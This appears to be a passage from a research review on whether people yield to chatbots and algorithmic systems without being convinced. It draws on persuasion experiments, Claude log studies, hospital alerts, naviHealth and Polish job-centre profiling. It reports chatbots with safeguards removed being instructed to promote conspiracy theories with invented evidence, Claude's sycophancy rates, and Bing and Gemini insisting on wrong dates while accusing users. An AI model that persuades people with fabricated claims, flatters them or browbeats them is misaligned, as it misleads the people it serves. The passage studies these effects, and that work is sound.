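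Lasting change of this size is difficult to explain as giving in. People could try to match their earlier ratings to be consistent, but after two months they would need to remember roughly what they had said and still care about it. They also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the chat had not mentioned, and someone who only wanted to end a dispute about the moon landing has no reason to change their ratings of other theories. A wish to seem sensible to the researchers could explain both results, though it would have to last two months too.

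How long a belief change lasts is less useful for telling persuasion from deference, since a person can go on believing something for months because a trusted source said it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that participants seriously considered the arguments and internalized them, since superficial persuasion tends to fade, but they acknowledge that they have not confirmed the psychological process. People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, which suggests that some of them relied partly on the source.

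A view that fades may still have been sincere, so fading alone does not show that someone gave in without being convinced. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. The loss of the rest does not indicate how many participants had merely given in.

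There is also very little evidence about how long people keep a false answer that a chatbot has talked them into. Researchers who deliberately mislead people have an ethical duty to correct them quickly, which usually rules out a long follow-up. In 1.2 per cent of cases in the 2024 conspiracy study, participants named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not reduce belief in these true theories on average, but there were too few cases for a useful estimate.

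### Private beliefs and public posts

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) misled people with chatbots. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 per cent of the theories as false, so the chatbots arguing in favour were mostly promoting falsehoods, though to people who were undecided rather than sure of a correct answer.

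The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly. Standard GPT-4o produced similar results. Participants could leave after their second message, but sent four or five on average.

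Participants do not seem to have found being contradicted unpleasant. In the first study, they rated their chatbot on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). The average was 0.41 among those whose chatbot argued against the theory and 0.83 among those whose chatbot argued in favour, both on the collaborative side of neutral.

After the chats that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that they had probably read false claims, and a second chatbot rebutted these claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first chat. This drop fits conviction and giving in equally well because the correction, like Asch's retest, removed both the pressure to agree and the reasons for believing. Participants who had believed the claims should change their minds on learning that they were false, and participants who had only pretended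 to agree could now stop.

The fourth study measured both what people believed and what they would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything. The table shows the results for chatbots instructed to promote the theory.

| Chatbot | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
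|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. The other three chatbots raised belief substantially, but none of them significantly increased the share of people who would post in favour of the theory. Claude reduced the share who would post against it by 5.5 percentage points, which was the only significant effect any of the three had on posting. When the chatbots were told to argue against a theory, belief fell about as much as it had risen, and posting changed much more. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

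Participants in the first three rows became more convinced but were not much more willing to say so. Giving in should produce the opposite pattern, with public statements changing more than beliefs. However, posting a dubious theory can damage a person's reputation, so someone might agree with a chatbot to end a discussion and still never repeat the claim in front of friends.

The chats against a theory changed what some people would say without changing what they believed. Among participants whose belief had not moved toward the chatbot's side, arguing against a theory still shifted what they would post more than arguing for it did. The difference was 9.7 points on a scale from −50 to 50 that combines a post's content with the chance of sharing it. Caution is a more likely explanation than compliance, although a public change without a private one is the mark of compliance. Someone who keeps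 a belief but decides not to share it has not stated the chatbot's answer. And because all these participants started out undecided, even a post against the theory may not have contradicted what they thought.

### When a chatbot makes more claims than anyone can check

In the fourth conspiracy study, the chatbots wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. This is an extreme case of what Itakura called quantitative dominance. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need almost 11 minutes to read that much. The median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes, including the time participants spent typing, so many of them must have skimmed.

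Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended heavily on how much information it supplied. They told their models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, while a plain instruction to be persuasive moved them by 8.3. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

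The evidence mostly counts against the idea that so many claims pressure people into giving in because they cannot answer them all. Participants could leave after two turns for the same fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They recorded their opinions on a scale after the chat, when they did not have to rebut anything. Strategies with more claims also led people to report learning more.

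The conspiracy studies also help test whether the volume of text wears people down, because the content changed while the amount stayed the same. Standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, with nearly the same number of substantive claims, both when it could invent evidence and when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims. But with only accurate claims allowed, the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. This was partly because the model now sometimes argued against the theory, but even when it argued in favour, the effect was only 64 per cent as large. If volume had been wearing people down, accurate claims should have worked about as well as invented ones. The two versions went to separately recruited groups, so the comparison is not randomized, but it is consistent with the finding in *Just the Facts* that removing the evidence weakened a chatbot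 far more than shortening its replies did.

People can be convinced by a large number of claims without weighing them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a chat of average length, a user would have about 20 seconds to read and check each one. Some users probably follow a few of the arguments and take the rest on trust, or infer from the number of facts that the chatbot must know the subject. They would then be deferring to the chatbot, even if they feel that the evidence persuaded them.

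Their trust may also be misplaced. Only 62 per cent of that model's claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the false claims themselves made chatbots more persuasive, and telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods may matter more for conspiracy theories, where true evidence is scarce, than for political questions on which both sides can cite real facts.

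## What records of real chatbot conversations show

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, and in many they also told the chatbot which side to take. People who use chatbots for their own purposes ask questions they care about and can leave whenever they like. Laboratory results, such as the 42 per cent of students who dropped a correct answer after a chat, therefore can't show how often people yield in daily life. Records of real conversations might, but the two large studies below were designed to answer other questions.

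### Friction in half of all conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. They wrote questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and an Anthropic tool called Clio grouped the answers into clusters. The researchers received only the clusters' descriptions, sizes and breakdowns.

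"Friction" in this study means anything that slows or blocks users' progress toward their goal. It includes vague requests, links that the model can't open and rounds of clarification, so it covers much more than the burden of disagreeing. The labelling model labelled 49.7 per cent of conversations as having friction. The most common source, at 42.0 per cent of those conversations, was a vague request that the model then misread. Hallucination, in which a model makes up false information, accounted for 8.3 per cent of them, or about 4 per cent of all conversations. Most friction evidently did not involve a dispute about what is true.

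Users tried to recover in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction. The labelling model judged the friction productive in 81.5 per cent of the conversations where users challenged Claude's reasoning, and in 76.8 per cent of those where they corrected a factual error. Objecting to Claude therefore seems worthwhile fairly often, though people probably object mainly when they have good grounds.

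The label "productive" covers any friction that leads to clarification, deeper understanding or better output, whether or not the user prevailed. If Claude wrongly talked a user out of 1932 as the bridge's opening date, the labelling model might record that the user had learned something, because it had only the conversation to go on and no independent record of the date.

### Where giving in would disappear

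Shao and colleagues sorted users' responses to friction into four types. The most common was addressing the problem (72.9 per cent), which includes correcting the model, rephrasing the request and starting over. Disambiguating means asking questions to check for a misunderstanding. Advancing means moving on from the model's response, for instance by accepting a correction it offers. In the fourth type, no recovery, the user drops the topic or switches to another.

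The last three types together make up about 27 per cent. The researchers also classed responses as active or passive, and 21.3 per cent were not active. If addressing and disambiguating are always active, as their descriptions suggest, then advancing and no recovery together account for between 21 and 27 per cent of conversations with friction.

People who gave in would most naturally fall under "advancing", along with people Claude had convinced and people who had accepted its answer without thinking. That category also includes users who pushed past a refusal by claiming urgency or appealing to emotion, which is nearly the opposite of giving in. The "no recovery" category includes both people who lost interest in a topic and people who tired of an argument but kept their view.

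Giving in could be more common than even the 27 per cent suggests, because Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. If a user objects three times and then types "fine, you're right", the labelling model may describe only the objections, and the conversation would then count as addressing the problem.

Users who left the chat are even harder to find. The researchers counted restarts only when they happened within the same chat (0.8 per cent), and they note that their analysis misses people who left it altogether. If a record stops after Claude's third message in favour of 1934, the user may have accepted that date or may have closed the window still sure of 1932. This is a serious gap because, for most users, closing the window is the easiest way to go on disagreeing.

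### How far to trust the labels

Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. At first the model's labels matched the researchers' own 56 per cent of the time. The researchers then revised the questions until the labels matched on all ten. This is a weak test because they used the same conversations to improve the questions and to check them. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 per cent.

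WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a report on the programme that supplied the data, reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

The 49.7 per cent is more reliable than the figures for users' responses because it comes from a yes-or-no question. The others come from open-ended descriptions that Clio clustered and the researchers then sorted by hand. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, so the 78.7 per cent is a rough guide at best.

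The labels for users' tone, which call for the same caution, bear on whether people yield to Claude out of politeness. The labelling model rated users' tone as blunt in 81.5 per cent of conversations, polite in 5.6 per cent and deferential in 0.4 per cent. Anthropic also describes early results from a University of Oxford group, which suggest that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Both findings count against the idea that users feel obliged to agree. But a blunt user may still give in because an argument has become tedious, and the Oxford result doesn't show how the disputes ended.

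Companies that study sycophancy in their logs look at the AI yielding to users, rather than users yielding to the AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude kept its position when users challenged it, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). A similar classifier could check whether users keep their positions, but what they type may not show whether they were convinced.

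### Conversations in which users hand over their judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to the question of whose judgment prevails. They used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to look for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. Users' values seldom appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this to happen. They rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales:

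- Reality distortion potential, such as when Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- Value judgment distortion potential, when a user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion potential, when a user hands over personal decisions or has Claude script personal messages.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

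The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

They checked the labels more thoroughly than Shao and colleagues did, but the published test is lenient. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would pass that test on every conversation except those humans rated severe. An initial screening step also missed a little over 10 per cent of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

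None of these categories captures yielding under pressure. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment would cover people who act on an answer they privately reject, at least if doing so goes against their values. But their scale for actions measures how much users delegate, and someone who argues with Claude and then gives way hasn't delegated anything. The reality scale rates what Claude wrote, so an invented account of construction delays could raise the rating whether or not the user believed it. Sharma and colleagues also recorded "authority projection", which includes phrases that sound like deference, such as "you know better than me".

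In most of the flagged conversations, Claude and the user agreed. Distorted beliefs most often arose because Claude validated what users already thought, and users usually asked for that validation and built on it. Pushback was rare when people sought moral verdicts and somewhat more common when they sought instructions. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who had agreed only to escape an unpleasant argument would probably have given fewer thumbs-ups.

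One cluster of about 50 cases is closer to giving in. Users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The cluster's summary includes one user's regret, paraphrased as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these people may have doubted the message when they sent it, which would mean they acted on the AI's answer against their own judgment. Others may have been happy with it until they got a bad reply. They had asked for the drafts, so there is little reason to think they were avoiding an argument with Claude.

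### Two arguments about what year it was

Some users have published their own arguments with chatbots in which they did not give in. In February 2023, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022, which it said was in the future, even though it gave the current date as 12 February 2023.

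The user corrected the year several times. The chatbot answered, "I'm sorry, but I'm not wrong. Trust me on this one," according to PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted*. When the user pointed out that their device also showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the device might have a virus, Firstpost reported. It also threatened to end the conversation unless it got an apology, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Bing Unbound*. The user instead posted the exchange on Reddit under the title "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing", which Willison quotes.

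The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument in November 2025, when he tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025 and suggested he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it had live information, it accepted the date and apologized. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that Karpathy shared the exchange on X, where other users described trying to convince chatbots of facts such as who held political office.

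In the cost model, these are the easiest disputes for a user to win. Both users were practically certain of the year, could check it at a glance, and didn't need the chatbot to agree. Because a chatbot that gets the year wrong is funny, continuing the argument also gave them something to post, and they may have preferred a longer one. An ordinary user who vaguely remembers when a bridge opened has none of these advantages.

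Anecdotes like these can't show how often people hold out. Those who gave in have little reason to publish the conversation, and a dull dispute about a bridge wouldn't have reached the news. Screenshots may also leave out part of an exchange, and *Fortune* wrote that users had "allegedly" shared theirs. The two cases do show that a chatbot can be insistent, accusatory and wrong without the user giving in.

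### A log study that could find people who gave in

A more useful study would start with disputes in which the user was verifiably right. Each dispute would need to show the user stating an answer, the chatbot contradicting it and the user objecting at least once. Researchers would then check the user's answer against an outside source, such as a calendar, a calculation or an official record. A model could search for likely disputes, but people should read and code them, with the users' permission.

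The coders would record how each dispute ended, how long it lasted and whether the user still needed something from the chatbot. Some days later, the researchers would ask the user the same factual question and how sure they are of their answer, using a form the chatbot never sees. The table shows how the researchers would combine the two records.

| How the dispute ended | User privately still prefers their own answer | User privately prefers the chatbot's answer |
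|---|---|---|
| The user stated the chatbot's answer | Probably gave in | Convinced, or accepted it without reflection |
| The user changed the subject or left | Held out without saying so | Convinced without saying so |
| The chatbot conceded | Held out | Came to doubt a correct answer anyway |

The follow-up matters because much of what users do happens outside the chat, where chat records can't show it. This includes 13 of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic's *AI fluency index* uses to define good use of AI. The form should also ask whether the user has looked up the answer since the chat. Comparing disputes in which the chatbot was wrong with those in which it was right would show whether people concede more readily to good arguments than to bad ones.

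Such a study would need a lot of conversations. If one chat in 500 contained a suitable dispute and the user were right in half of them, a sample the size of Shao and colleagues' would yield about 250 cases. If a third of those users answered the follow-up and a tenth of that third had stated the chatbot's answer, the researchers would have about eight people to study. Users who left in annoyance would be underrepresented if they were less willing to reply. Researchers can't currently use Clio for the follow-up because they receive only totals and can't link a conversation to a later answer. Users would have to volunteer before any dispute began, and knowing that someone might read their chats could make them argue differently.

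## Workplaces and services where disagreeing with the system is costly

Nurses, benefits clerks and bank customers often can't ignore a system's answer when they disagree with it, because the answer takes effect unless they do extra work, get permission or risk a penalty. A user who disagrees with a chatbot about when a bridge opened, by contrast, can close the window and keep their own view. If people often give in without being convinced, there should be evidence of it in workplaces and services like these, where disagreeing has consequences.

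### A drug alert that took effort to override

The strongest evidence comes from a hospital trial that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. They tested a simple software rule, not a chatbot. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications, so hospital ordering systems warn doctors who try to prescribe both. But doctors see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

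According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom's team therefore designed a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to this alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. They counted clinicians as complying if they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians complied after 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2 per cent), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the other group (13.5 per cent).

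The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug when they needed it. Two were waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, and the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that leaving some patients with the usual check would be unethical.

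The chatbot experiments could not measure the effect of making disagreement harder, because disagreeing was about equally easy for everyone. Strom's team randomly assigned clinicians to alerts that took more or less effort to override, so differences between the clinicians are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. The 194 hard-stop alerts stopped 111 orders. At the other group's rate, they would have stopped about 26, so the remaining 85 or so seem to be due to the hard stop.

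The trial doesn't show how many of those 85 decisions were cases of giving in, because nobody asked the clinicians privately what they thought. A blocked order may have convinced some of them that the danger was serious. The two groups also got their warnings from different sources, software and a pharmacist, so effort was not the only difference. In four cases the alert delayed treatment a patient needed, but the trial doesn't show whether the doctor believed at the time that the patient needed it. A better-controlled trial would give everyone the same warning, let half dismiss it with one click, and later ask both groups in confidence whether the patient had needed both drugs.

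### The legal risk of overruling an AI

Radiologists can usually reject an AI's finding without trouble at the time, but doing so may count against them later if they are wrong and the patient sues. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, members of the public judged such cases as if they were jurors. According to AZmed, a radiology AI company, the 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the case differed in whether an AI had also read the scan and, if so, whether it had agreed with the radiologist.

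Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, one of the study's leaders, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI. Penn State adds that mock jurors were less likely to find radiologists liable for a mistake when they had agreed with the AI than when they had disagreed with it.

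The jurors may have been reasoning well, since an abnormality that software could find was probably visible to a careful doctor. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they judged radiologists less severely when they also learned the AI's error rates. That makes sense too, because a warning from a program that often raises false alarms is weaker evidence that the doctor was careless.

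A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. When the radiologist had reviewed it once, nearly 75 per cent of the mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Radiologists who worry about lawsuits can therefore partly protect themselves by reviewing the scan again, without agreeing with the AI.

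Strom's alert made every override inconvenient, whereas a lawsuit threatens only doctors who turn out to be wrong. A radiologist who is 99 per cent sure a scan is clear has little to fear, but one who is 60 per cent sure might report an abnormality they think probably isn't there, or order another scan and so avoid taking a side.

These experiments tested jurors, and there seems to be no published study of doctors changing a diagnosis for fear of liability, so it is unknown whether radiologists do this. Penn State mentions research in which AI prompted physicians to change their minds about treatment, but the AI may have convinced them. Researchers could test the legal motive by randomly assigning radiologists to be told either that the AI's reading will stay in the patient's file or that it won't.

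### Nurses who doubted an alert

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But she said hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after a sepsis alert, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it. The *Wall Street Journal* published her account, which Becker's Hospital Review summarizes in *Nurses vs. AI*.

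A nurse in that position who follows the protocol is acting on an alert she doesn't believe. She may still think she is doing the right thing, because a rule requiring a response to every alert can be sensible even when a particular alert is mistaken. Following the protocol also doesn't require her to say that the patient has sepsis.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, but he refused until a doctor who had overheard the argument prescribed a different treatment. Hart faced pressure from a colleague with authority over him as well as from the software, though the article describes no formal penalty. A hospital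 spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, the burden of disagreeing with the system is mostly the time it takes. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, told *Scientific American* he estimated that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, but that hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests its systems. Both accounts can be true, since nurses may be free to reject an alert once they have spent the time checking it.

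These nurses chose to speak to reporters, and Beebe is also a union representative, so their stories can't show how common such conflicts are. The largest US nurses' union has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The campaign suggests that nurses fear punishment, but it doesn't show how often hospitals impose it.

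Objecting as a group may be easier than overriding a single alert. Before UC Davis Health piloted a wearable sensor called BioButton, Beebe used her right under the union's contract to request a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders. She later found the device's alerts vague. After the pilot, UC Davis Health decided not to adopt the device and said the alerts had offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

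### Case managers and a predicted length of stay

The best-documented penalties concern naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages nursing-home care for insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that prediction two days before the payment denial, asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria.

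In 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's predictions, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent. These figures come from internal documents obtained by STAT, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The article reports that case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Lynch, said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

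One per cent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. In a summary published by the Online Journalism Awards, STAT calls the figure an overall target, so it may have applied to an average. If so, a case manager could let one patient stay three extra days, but would need to make up nearly all of that time with other patients.

A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the algorithm's predictions "are estimates only" and that the company doesn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth likewise said that only medical directors make those decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. But even if a medical director signs every denial, the people who manage the cases can still be under pressure to match the prediction.

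A lawsuit against UnitedHealth also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* notes that the complaint cites STAT for this claim, so the lawsuit is not independent confirmation. The case was still at the expert evidence stage in September 2026, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's docket for *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

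There is less evidence about what case managers believed. Some employees told STAT that the technology was overriding their medical judgment, even when patients obviously still needed care. Any of them who followed the prediction anyway gave in without being convinced. Lynch, by contrast, missed the target and lost her job. Employees who thought the algorithm was usually right had little reason to contact a reporter, so nobody knows how many of the stays that matched a prediction ended against a case manager's judgment.

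### Job-centre clerks in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile and could get hardly any help. Counsellors could change the result but had to type a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all such changes.

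Of the counsellors, 49.3 per cent had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. In a later count, the share was below 4 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the time it took to justify a change and partly to possible checks by the ministry. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in 2015 most profiling interviews lasted four minutes or less. The evidence on penalties is weaker than in the naviHealth case because it describes possible scrutiny rather than actual punishment.

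Many counsellors probably agreed with the result on the other 99.42 per cent of profiles or had no time to form a view, so that figure does not measure how often they gave in. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer's verdict as final, while others saw it as one part of a broader assessment. An official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that 44 per cent of staff thought the tool useless in their daily work, though they may still have agreed with most of its results.

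Counsellors could also get the profile they wanted without overriding anything. They entered the answers to 16 of the program's 24 questions, and the unemployed person couldn't see what they had chosen. One approach was to make sure that homeless clients, whose situation did not fit the listed answers, ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it instead. A counsellor who does this has not given in, because the result matches their own judgment, but the official record shows that they agreed with the algorithm.

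The ministry had promoted profiling as more objective than clerks' assessments, though its handbook let clerks change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match their answers. HIIG reported in early 2018 that the government admitted some problems and planned to change the system. Later that year, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it, and the government abandoned profiling in 2019.

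### Customers who stop trying

Customers usually can't override a company's system, so they have to persuade it or reach a person who can help. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which collects complaints about banks and lenders, warned that some customers were getting stuck in "doom loops", where a chatbot keeps giving the same unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes someone who received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The chatbot kept telling this person to log in, which they couldn't do because they had no account. Another customer had a payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles".

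The report also warns that some chatbots recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and that others just repeat the record the customer says is wrong. Customers who then give up are unlikely to have been convinced, because the chatbot gave them no new reason to change their minds. In the experiments with arguing chatbots, people who switched had usually heard arguments for the other answer. The burden of continuing is therefore a better explanation for these customers giving up than for people switching in the experiments.

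But the complaints don't show how many customers give up, because they cover only people who cared enough to complain. The CFPB cites a survey in which 78 per cent of people who had used a chatbot needed a human afterwards because the chatbot had failed to help. Many of them may have got what they wanted in the end. The agency also accepts that chatbots can help with basic questions, and notes that financial companies may defend them as faster and more efficient.

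Reliable figures on people who drop valid claims are hard to find, even in health insurance, where large sums can be at stake. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say that very few patients appeal when the company refuses to pay. Some of the others may accept the decision, while others may be too ill to challenge it or may not know they can. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that internal documents indicated insurers had sought ways to deny more of the expensive care patients need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers say they are making it easier for patients and doctors to get care approved. Even an exact count of denials would not show how many patients dropped valid claims.

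A customer can stop disputing a fee with a bank's chatbot without conceding that the bank is right. They may close the chat and still tell friends that the bank cheated them. If they then pay the fee, they have given in, because they have acted on an answer they still think is wrong. A customer who leaves the chat and sends a written complaint is still disputing the fee.

A bank customer who leaves a chat while still disagreeing with the AI system may lose money. If the bank records abandoned chats as resolved, it will count these customers together with those who got help. Researchers could separate the two groups by following up with customers privately and independently checking their original claims.

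### When a costly override is worth having

Making overrides difficult can protect people from bad decisions, which was the purpose of Strom's alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and that most of those that followed patients reported benefits for them too. Most of the alerts interrupted the clinician's work, but these results don't establish that hard overrides are better than easy ones. Easy overrides also have a weakness. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts may lead doctors to override the important ones along with the rest.

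How much it helps to make overrides difficult depends on how often people are right when they overrule the system. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the advisor 90 per cent, preventing all overrides would avoid 27 mistakes for every seven it caused.

The share of real overrides that are correct can be much closer to half. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, always accepting the AI's answer would have made participants only one percentage point more accurate than they were when they could reject it freely. The published switching rates imply that slightly under half of their overrides were correct, so blocking them all would have prevented nearly as many good decisions as bad ones.

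That experiment may also understate how useful overrides are in a hospital, because participants judged the students from records alone, while nurses also see their patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher, told *Scientific American* that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart objected to the fluids because of a catheter he could see. Hospitals could still learn how often nurses are right when they overrule an alert only by following what happened to the patients.

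Making a system moderately difficult to override mostly discourages people who are unsure or who think the matter is trivial. This improves decisions if people who feel sure are also more likely to be right, but on the tricky questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who felt sure were often wrong. The difficulty also weighs more on people who are short of time. A clerk with 234 clients may leave a mistaken profile alone when a less busy colleague would have corrected it.

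Deterrents to disagreement also differ in whether they distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A written justification lets a supervisor see why someone disagreed, and legal liability depends on whether the doctor was wrong. But under a strict length-of-stay target, a case manager who keeps a frail patient in care for a good reason misses the target by just as much as one who has misjudged the case.

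## Design changes tested to keep users' judgment their own

Override rules and penalties affect people after an AI has given its answer. Designers can also change how or when the AI answers, by having it ask for the user's view first, express doubt, give no advice on some questions or word its disagreement more gently. These changes can stop people from following wrong advice, but they can also stop them from following right advice, and some annoy users.

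### When fewer harmful switches lower accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot and its users disagree about 200 two-option questions. The users are right about 80 and the chatbot about 120. The designers compare a firm style with a softer one.

| | Firm style | Softer style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches, when the user was right (80 disputes) | 30 | 20 |
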